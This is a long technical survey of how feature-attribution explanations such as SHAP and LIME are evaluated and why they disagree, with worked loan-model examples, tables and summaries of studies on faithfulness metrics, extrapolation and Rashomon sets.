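| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

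Their own measure did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and they do not claim that it is better.

Infidelity detected noise but gave the shuffled explanation the better score about two-thirds of the time. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because infidelity mainly tests the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. The settings may also have contributed. The test used small random changes to the input, and Yeh and colleagues had proved that the gradient is the best possible explanation for such changes. The explanations tested here instead describe contributions relative to an average. The result is a good reason not to use infidelity in this way, but it is weaker evidence about infidelity with larger changes.

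Sparseness and complexity both measure how concentrated the attributions are, and both usually gave the damaged version a better score. Noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which makes an explanation look more focused. Neither metric is supposed to measure fidelity, but benchmarks often print them beside fidelity scores, where a reader may assume that a better score means a better explanation.

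The good result for max-sensitivity deserves some suspicion. The metric measures stability, so even an explainer that ignores the input would get a perfect score. It passed this test because noise and shuffling both make curves jagged. A smooth but wrong curve could still score well. A damage test only shows that a metric detects the kinds of damage the researchers tried.

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge other limits. They damaged the curves and derived the attributions from them, and damaging the attributions directly might produce a different order. They used only tabular data and did not tune the number of bins or the settings of the other metrics. Their own measure adds up one-feature curves, so an explanation gains nothing by describing interactions, and one that spread its content over forty features would score well even though few people could use it. Software details can also affect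 scores. LIME's code stores a second copy of its regression coefficients with the signs reversed, and reading the wrong copy turns a positive score negative.

### Other tests against known answers

Several other studies find that some common measures can score a bad explanation above a better one. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) damaged explainers for images, text and time series by increasing amounts. Completely random explainers sometimes scored higher on a standard removal measure than ones that matched the known answer. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong image explanation that beat leading methods on existing metrics. In *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explainers for models that read documents, infidelity showed no correlation with the other fidelity metrics. Selbæk and Hammer, by contrast, found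 a correlation of 0.43 between infidelity and their own measure when they ranked the four explainers on the same model.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues train the model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, and then never remove a larger share during the evaluation than they did in training. Unlike ROAR, this needs only one round of training for all explainers. It also avoids a leak in ROAR, where the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class to the retrained model. Their metric recovered the known order of the damaged explainers better than earlier metrics did. But it runs on a modified copy of the model, which an auditor with only query access cannot make.

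When explanations are tested against a pattern planted in the data, the pattern's position is known, but the model may not rely on it. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated time series of 150 steps with a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a known position. The height or length of the pattern differed between the two classes. The researchers scored each explanation by how well it located the pattern and by how much the prediction suffered when the highlighted steps were removed first. The first score was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, while the second was higher for the other class in six. For individual cases, the average correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

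The removal score may still be right. As Baer and colleagues note, a classifier may recognize a raised section of the series from its edges alone. An explanation that highlights only the edges would then be faithful to the model but miss most of the pattern. Their result does rule out using one score as a substitute for the other.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that even for linear models, whose weights are visible, the explanation that scores best on the deletion test depends on how features are replaced. Suppose a model has weights of 3 and 1, and the input has the values 1 and 10. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 3 for the first feature and 10 for the second. Adding the same noise to each feature changes the output three times as much for the first. The best explanation multiplies each weight by its input value when the test uses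 zeros, and gives the weights alone when it uses noise. Both describe the model correctly, so the test partly measures whether the explainer and the evaluator chose the same replacement. Shanklin and colleagues make the broader point that even a reliable metric may measure the wrong thing for a given use.

Another approach is to test a measure on models whose correct explanation is known in advance. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, examined models that rely on a protected feature but are built to make explainers name a different one. (A Rashomon set is a group of models with similar predictions.) Their metric, AXE, comes from an earlier paper, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). It keeps only the top features in an explanation, finds the real cases most similar on those features,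 and checks whether the model's predictions for them match the one being explained. AXE scored the correct explanation higher every time.

AXE has an advantage over removal tests because it never alters an input, but correlated features are a weakness. For the lender with both annual and monthly income in its data, an explanation that names the column the model ignores would score just as well, because either column predicts the model's output. The perfect result therefore applies to hidden features that the other columns do not predict.

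Similar tests exist for explanations that language models write in prose. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits facts in a model to create two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions answer that Paris is not the capital of France, but one has been edited to make Berlin the capital and the other London. Each explanation is therefore faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. The paper tests seven metrics on four tasks with two models, and no metric identified the faithful explanations significantly better than chance in all eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable metric, which paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 50% in all eight, but significantly so in only five.

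Some of the lowest scores are weaker evidence against the metrics than they appear. Two metrics scored close to zero, but they usually return only a pass or a fail, and the test counts a tie as a failure. On one of the tasks, the models often assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the unfaithful one, which suggests that the edits had not fully worked.

These tests support using some metrics to compare explanations, but not to certify that a single explanation is faithful. Faithfulness correlation ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one 98% of the time on tabular data, but it averaged 0.30 for explanations read directly from a decision tree. A good explanation could therefore score 0.30, and a lender can't set a pass mark without knowing what a good explanation would score on its own model.

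*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that every new metric come with evidence of its validity and its correlation with related metrics. Evaluators can also run a basic check by shuffling an explanation's attributions among the features and seeing whether the real explanation scores better than the shuffled one. If the metric only queries the model, this check needs no access to the model's internals or training data.

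## What goes wrong when explainers test inputs that never occur?

When features are correlated, an explainer that changes some of them and keeps the rest produces inputs unlike the real data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, both of which shuffling a column can create. The model still returns a prediction for such a person, and the explainer averages it with the others.

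Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the training examples, so it does not determine what number the model should return for an input that never occurs. Two models that agree on all the examples fit equally well, even if their outputs differ elsewhere.

### What models return away from the data

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou studied this behaviour in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. They generated data with two strongly correlated features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and an outcome equal to *x*₁ plus noise. They then trained 100 random forests and 100 neural networks and examined their outputs at the points that permutation importance uses.

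Shuffling creates points with a high *x*₁ and a low *x*₂, where there are no training cases. A decision tree can only return an average of the nearest cases it has, which have a similar *x*₁ or a similar *x*₂ depending on which feature the tree split on. The forest averages over its trees, so its output in this region changes with *x*₂, and *x*₂ looks more important than it should. The neural networks' predictions varied much more from network to network away from the data than near it, and this variation also inflates the importance scores.

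The choice of method also changed the ranking on real data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation, but low when they shuffled the temperature column and trained a new forest. As with ROAR, the new forest can rely on related columns such as the season, so the low rank does not prove that the original forest ignored temperature.

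Errors can be far larger in models that extrapolate freely. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices, and it predicted held-out prices well (R-squared 0.92). For one house, worth 8.8 thousand dollars, the model predicted 6.0, but SHAP attributed 448 to the local tax rate. The model had returned about −1,000 for one of the queries used to compute that attribution. Highway access had SHAP values as low as about −400. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the total still looks normal.

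Borgonovo and colleagues found little effect on SHAP or permutation importance for a random forest trained on the same data. A forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in its training data, so they can't reach −1,000. Its predictions can still be wrong, as the simulation with *x*₁ and *x*₂ shows, but they don't look unusual.

### Two loan models that agree on every real applicant

The loan example has so far assumed that all four kinds of applicant are equally common. Suppose instead that real applicants have either both features or neither, in equal numbers. The lender is comparing its original model with one that ignores income:

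| High income | Clean history | Share of applicants | Original model | History-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| No | Yes | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

No test on real applicants can distinguish the models, but SHAP can if it fills in missing features from the marginal distribution, which means drawing them from the background data while ignoring the features already known. When only income is known, half the filled-in inputs have a high income and a poor history. The original model scores these 0.5, and the history-only model scores them 0.2. The value of knowing income is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65 for the original model and (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.50 for the history-only model.

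The alternative is to fill in from the conditional distribution, using only values that occur together with the known ones. Everyone with a high income has a clean history, so the value of knowing income is 0.8 for both models. The complete calculation for the applicant with both features is:

| Known features | Marginal, original model | Marginal, history-only model | Conditional, either model |
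|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| History | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **SHAP value of income** | **0.20** | **0** | **0.15** |
| **SHAP value of history** | **0.10** | **0.30** | **0.15** |

Marginal SHAP values correctly show that the history-only model ignores income. However, the entire difference between the two marginal explanations comes from applicants who do not exist. Conditional SHAP values avoid such applicants, but they give income half the credit in a model that never uses it.

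### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper defined SHAP values with conditional expectations but assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible, so KernelSHAP fills in missing features from their marginal distribution. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast SHAP method for tree-based models, also do this by default. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

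Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was the right definition. An explanation should show what each input does to the output, which requires setting the input, not just observing it. A lender who learns that an applicant has a high income should also expect a clean history, because the two go together. But if a clerk types "high income" into the form, the history field stays the same. Marginal filling-in corresponds to what the clerk does. It also requires no theory of how income and repayment affect each other in the world, because only the causal link from the program's inputs to its output matters.

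To support this, they compared the two versions on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. The marginal values came much closer to these contributions. But marginal SHAP computes exactly this formula for a linear model, so the experiment was almost bound to favor it. Their argument about setting inputs is stronger.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional version. They argue that two models with the same outputs on all real data should get the same explanation, and that querying a model where it has had no training is not a controlled study of how it works. They compared conditional and marginal explanations on synthetic data with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the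 outliers, the first five features were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. The model they explained was an outlier detector that classified every case correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five largest SHAP values. Marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more, while conditional explanations failed far less often.

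The errors arose because marginal filling-in combines features from cases near 0 with features from cases near 1, which creates new outliers. This is a failure if the reader wants to know what is unusual about the case. But the test defines the correct answer by how the data were generated rather than how the detector computes its score, so it favours the conditional version, much as the linear models favoured the marginal one.

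Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the application. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them, in order, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The model was again linear in its features, which gives marginal values an advantage in this test, but the result still matters to applicants who act on their explanations. In the history-only loan model, the refused applicant with neither feature gets conditional SHAP values of −0.15 each for income and history. If she raised her income in response, her score would stay at 0.2.

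Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gives credit to genes that the model left out but that carry the same information. This suits a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who wants to learn about the disease rather than the model.

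Frye and colleagues provide further evidence that conditional values describe the information in the data. They explained a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes/no answers about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP values of the original forest.

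Conditional values can even give credit to a feature not among the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, then added body mass index to the explanation. It received a substantial share of the credit because it is correlated with the other features. They suggest this could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers removed, although a simple correlation check might do the same.

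In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22. Marginal values depend on outputs that may have nothing to do with what the model learned. Slack and colleagues (2020), whose work the paper discusses, built models that discriminate but whose explanations look harmless. Conditional values depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose the lender's table also has a "no missed payments" column that always matches the history column. Conditional SHAP then gives three features 0.10 each instead of two features 0.15 each, so income's value falls by a third although no model has changed. If the model ignores the new column, marginal SHAP gives it zero and leaves the other values unchanged.

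The marginal version is usually the better choice for an auditor, a developer looking for bugs or an applicant who wants to change a decision, because all of them need to know what the model does with its inputs. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) adds that regulators may want to know how a deployed model treats hypothetical cases, including ones outside the data. The original loan model will refuse the first applicant with a clean history and a low income, while the history-only model will approve them, and only marginal values can reveal this difference beforehand. Conditional values suit questions about what predicts the outcome. When to use each is not settled, however. Sarpong and Commey note that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because marginal ones can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

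### Remedies and their costs

Conditional values require a conditional distribution for every set of known features, and real data rarely contain enough matching cases to estimate these distributions directly. One can model the distributions and sample from them, or train a regression to predict the black box's output from the known features alone. The regression works because the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the average output given those features. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, offers both methods. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) found that regression, once trained, produces explanations considerably faster than sampling.

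Frye and colleagues tried one method of each kind. They trained a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values for the missing features, and a network that predicts the black box's output when some features are hidden. On handwritten digits, the error in the estimated values was 0.0448 with marginal filling-in, 0.0257 with the generative model and 0.0121 with the network. The network also needed about a tenth as many queries, but it has to be retrained for each new black box. The generative model depends only on the data, so it can be reused for any number of black boxes.

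Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how well current methods work. They used TabPFN, a network trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. For each set of features, they compared the estimated value with the model's actual output and averaged the squared differences. This average cannot reach zero, because knowing only a few features does not fully determine the output.

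| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Error, marginal | Error, best conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish) | 8 | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 |

The marginal column shows how badly marginal filling-in estimates conditional values, but that is not a reason to avoid it when the goal is marginal values. TabPFN was the best method for abalone and diabetes, but a random forest was more accurate for wine, where the black box was also a random forest. On the abalone data, TabPFN took about 4 minutes, while the best earlier method took roughly 12 hours. On census data with 14 features and 16,384 possible feature sets, it took three days instead of 35 to explain the predictions for 162 people. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods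 ran on ordinary processors.

These methods also need more than query access. An auditor can compute marginal values with a few rows of background data, but needs a large, representative sample to estimate how thirty features depend on one another. If that estimate is wrong, the explanation is wrong too, even if every query returned the black box's true output.

Chen and colleagues found a faster solution to the gene problem by replacing the Lasso model with Elastic Net, a related method that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Marginal SHAP values for an Elastic Net model recovered the relevant genes about as well as conditional values for the Lasso model. Fitting the Elastic Net model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Changing the model is an option for scientists who train their own, but not for someone who has to explain a model already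 in use.

Other remedies keep the marginal approach but exclude unrealistic inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, train a classifier to recognize realistic inputs and average the black box's outputs only over those. They report that the results depend less on correlations than conditional values do. But in the loan example, the classifier would reject every input with just one of the two features. This leaves the same averages as conditional filling-in, so income would again get 0.15 in the model that ignores it. *RelShap* (2026) points out that the explanations may also depend on how good the classifier is.

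*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead multiplies each model output by the probability density of the input, so that rare inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product of the model and the density, not the model itself. In their counterexample, the two features are independent and standard normal, and the model is exp(*x*₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−*x*₁²/2), which cancels the model. The method therefore gives *x*₁ zero credit, although *x*₁ is the only feature the model uses.

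For permutation importance, Borgonovo and colleagues predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part the prediction misses. They first transform the values to a normal distribution, which keeps the shuffled values within the feature's observed range. In the regression on house prices, the importance of one zoning feature fell from about 220 to 0.72. Some of that drop reflects a change in what is measured, since the restricted score counts only information that the other features lack. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the shuffled data follow the original distribution only for the case where a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another.

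They also compare how the model's outputs are distributed during the explanation and on real data. This check takes little computation and would have detected the house price of −1,000. It would miss the problem in the loan example, where the original model gives the nonexistent applicants scores of 0.5 and 0.3, well within the normal range.

Avoiding unrealistic inputs may also make explanations harder to read. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts in a user study found SHAP clearest when it drew each missing feature separately, which creates even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal sampling.

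A lender could avoid the problem by treating income and history as a single feature. The pair would get 0.30 in both models, without any off-data queries. But income and history would no longer get separate numbers, and a refused applicant would probably want to know which one to work on.

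## Why do explanations of the same prediction disagree?

Two analysts who explain the same loan decision can get different lists of features. They may have run the same explainer with different random samples or settings, or used different explainers. They may even have explained different models, since a lender can retrain its model and get another that is just as accurate. Only some of these differences mean one of the lists is wrong.

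### One explainer, run more than once

LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so a second run on the same input gives slightly different numbers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studies this variation for SHAP with the model held fixed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures it for both methods. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then explained each of 120 predictions three times with KernelSHAP and five times with LIME. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. The comparison favours KernelSHAP because it ran the model on about 60,000 inputs per explanation, while LIME ran it on 5,000.

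Decisions about how to represent the data can change an explanation more than random sampling does. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that grouping ages into bins can change SHAP values substantially even if the model stays the same. To test whether this effect is larger than the difference between two runs, Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before it reached the model. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed more than it did between runs in all six binning schemes, but LIME's did in only two. In the other four, binning may still have affected LIME's attribution, but by no more than the variation between runs.

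At most 5.8% of people moved to a different predicted class. Depending on the bins, 45% to 94% kept the same class but had a large change in their SHAP value for age. The order of the features stayed nearly the same, so a reader who looks only at the ranking would rarely notice these changes.

Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning the ages has exactly the same effect as explaining the original model for a person with the binned age, against background data with binned ages. One of the binning schemes replaces every age from 44 to 90 with 67. The SHAP value for a 45-year-old is then the correct value for someone aged 67, because the model received 67. Anyone who doesn't know about the binning will misread it as the value for age 45.

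### Nearly identical inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. To measure this, they search the inputs *x*′ close to *x* for the largest value of

‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where *e* is the explanation. A large value means that a small change in the input can change the explanation a great deal. They concluded that most methods of the time, including LIME and SHAP, were not robust in this sense. The measure has no natural pass mark, so they used it to compare methods with one another.

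A high value can also be correct. Suppose the loan model counts an income as high from 40,000 upwards. With the four kinds of applicant equally common, two applicants with clean histories would get these SHAP values:

| Income | Score | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 39,999 | 0.3 | −0.225 | 0.075 |

The two applicants' explanations differ sharply because the model's output changes sharply at the cut-off. An explainer that gave both applicants similar numbers would hide that change. Unstable explanations are better evidence of a faulty explainer where the model's outputs change smoothly.

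*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives an upper bound on the ratio above for C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise to the input. The bound is the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise therefore makes the explanation more stable, but it also widens the neighbourhood, and a straight line usually fits a wide neighbourhood less well.

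### Different explainers on one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

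Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. As an example, suppose one explainer gives a loan applicant 0.40 for income, 0.30 for history, −0.20 for debt and 0.10 for age, and another gives 0.35 for income, 0.25 for debt, 0.20 for history and 0.05 for age. With the top three features, the scores are:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
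| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order over chosen features (here all four) | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order (here all six) | 0.83 |

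They used these measures to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that need the model's gradients. The data were COMPAS records (seven features), German loan applications (twenty features), news articles and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but this means little because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three. For the news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, possibly because they were ranking a small number of image segments.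 Krishna and colleagues found at least as much disagreement for neural networks as for logistic regression.

In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from industry, each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. They judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed 68% of the time. When the explanations disagreed and one came from KernelSHAP, participants said they would rely on KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its result matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons shows that an explanation is faithful to the model.

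Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, seven resolved disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The first two groups make up the 86% reported in the paper's summary, which describes the rules as arbitrary. The sample is small, but the result fits a later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which many respondents did not know how to check an explanation.

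### Methods as local approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju explain why the methods disagree. They treat an explanation as the simple model *g* that best imitates the black box *f* around the input *x*:

*g*\* = argmin over *g* of E[ ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*, ξ) ]

Here ξ is random noise that turns *x* into a nearby input, and ℓ is the loss, which measures the mismatch between *f* and *g* at that input. Eight methods are instances of this formula with a linear *g*. They differ in the noise, which defines the neighbourhood, and in whether the loss compares outputs or gradients.

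| Method | How it changes the input | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Switches features off, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches single features at random | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Adds normal noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds normal noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients |
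| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |

For a linear model, methods that add noise return the weights, while methods that switch features off or scale them return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The two lists can rank the features in opposite orders and both be right. This difference accounts for a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data, where the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with Gradient × Input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

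Han and colleagues also prove that every explanation does badly in some neighbourhood. No simple model can keep its largest error over all inputs below a certain minimum, and that error will show up in a neighbourhood that includes the input where it occurs. In the loan model, the minimum is 0.05, which the equally weighted fit achieves. LIME with a very narrow kernel gets three inputs exactly right but misses the fourth by 0.2. The theorem doesn't apply when the black box is itself linear, because one line can then be right everywhere.

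In one set of experiments, methods that switch features off or scale them did best when the test replaced features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the black box when the black box is linear. For continuous features, this requirement favours methods that add noise. Of the noise-adding methods in the table, only C-LIME works from the model's outputs alone. The requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the model responds to small changes. But someone who wants to know how much a feature contributed compared with a value of zero needs weight times value, so the requirement favours the first question over the second.

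This account covers only local feature attributions, not rules or counterfactuals, and some image methods, such as Grad-CAM, do not fit the formula. The table treats a missing feature as zero, but two KernelSHAP users can disagree just because they chose different background data. The account also does not establish which neighbourhood a loan applicant or a doctor needs, and Han and colleagues leave that choice to the user.

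Another approach is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to the training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement they accept. However, two explainers can agree and both be wrong, and the method does not help with a model that is already in use.

### Equally accurate models

Many different models can predict almost equally well on the same data. Together they are called the Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that these models can produce contradictory attributions for the same input, and that any action based on an attribution is then unreliable.

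*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made the same prediction, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear one.

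"The same prediction" here means only the same yes/no label. Two models can assign the same label to an input but give it different scores, and their outputs can also differ on the altered inputs that SHAP uses. If the models returned the same output for every input, their SHAP values would be identical, given the same background data, so differences in those values reflect differences between the models.

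Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no single ranking of features can suit all such models when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. Let φ*ⱼ*(*f*) be the importance of feature *j* in model *f*. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to *f* if it puts *j* above *k* whenever φ*ⱼ*(*f*) > φ*ₖ*(*f*).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
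- It is complete if, for every pair of features, it puts one above the other.

The proof assumes that the Rashomon set contains two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. The two loan models that agree on every real applicant are an example. With marginal SHAP, the approved applicant's values for income and history are 0.20 and 0.10 in the original model, and 0 and 0.30 in the history-only model. The proof then takes four steps:

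1. A complete ranking must put either income or history first. Suppose it puts income first.
2. A stable ranking must then put income first for the history-only model as well.
3. A ranking that is faithful to the history-only model must put history first, which is a contradiction.
4. If the ranking puts history first instead, the same argument applies to the original model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Under their definition of faithfulness, however, the theorem holds without completeness. A fixed ranking faithful to both models would have to put income above history and history above income, which is impossible. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may tie two features but must never put them in the wrong order.

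The theorem's practical importance depends on how often such pairs of models arise. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives another model with the same expected accuracy that ranks the two features in the opposite order. Gradient boosting, which builds small trees one after another, tends to produce such models because the feature used in the first tree leaves less for the other to explain. For two features with correlation ρ, the theory predicts that the first will be used 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other, or about 5.3 times as often at a correlation of 0.9. In simulations at that correlation, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

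Correlated features must also be about equally important to change places in order of importance. In breast cancer data, two measures of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, changed places 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In data from LendingClub, the peer-to-peer lender, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never changed places, because age was about three times as important.

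Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. A dataset counted as unstable if it had even one such pair, which is more likely when there are many features. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. In a simulated lending system with five correlated types of income, 43.2% of refused applicants got a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

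In the same study, running KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network with different background rows made 11% of feature pairs unstable, while training 20 different networks made 87% unstable. Using 200 background rows instead of 50 reduced the 11% to 4%. Reducing the explainer's noise with more background rows would therefore remove only a small part of the variation seen after retraining.

### Averaging over many models

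Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models with different random seeds and averages the size of their SHAP values. Interchangeable features then get about equal averages, and the analyst reports them as tied. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which features swapped ranks from 18.7% to 3.7%.

Some pairs need many more models. For the two measures of nucleus size, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so the averages of 50 were probably all identical. The paper's formula suggests that reducing the rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

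The ranking is incomplete because tied features have no order. The average also describes no particular model. Averaging over the two loan models gives 0.10 for income and 0.20 for history, although the original model gives income twice as much credit as history. An applicant whom the original model refused would get the wrong main reason. DASH is more useful for finding which features tend to matter for a given type of model and dataset than for explaining a decision by the model in use. It also requires the training data and many rounds of training, so an auditor with only query access cannot use it.

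If retraining reverses a model's SHAP ranking, the new model usually treats its inputs differently. A SHAP audit of the old model for reliance on a protected feature may still be correct, but the audit needs repeating after every retraining. Caraker and colleagues go too far when they describe such an audit as a coin flip that does not depend on the model's actual reliance.

### When a disagreement means an error

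If two runs with the same settings give different numbers, both are estimates of the same quantity and at least one is inaccurate. More samples will bring them closer together.

Two explainers may measure different things, so they can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct. An analyst therefore has to work out what each number implies about the model's outputs. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues that two explanations of a loan denial clearly disagreed, because bankruptcy had a positive contribution in one and a negative contribution in the other. Lundberg and Lee's sickness score provides an example in which both signs are correct. For a patient with both a fever and a cough, SHAP gives the fever +1 compared with a healthy patient. LIME with a very narrow kernel gives it −3, because removing only the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. If both numbers were supposed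 to predict the effect of removing only the fever, a single query to the model would show which was wrong.

When explanations come from different models, each can be correct about its own model. An applicant needs the explanation of the model that made the decision. For a scientist who wants to know what causes a disease, the disagreement suggests that the data are not enough to determine which feature matters.

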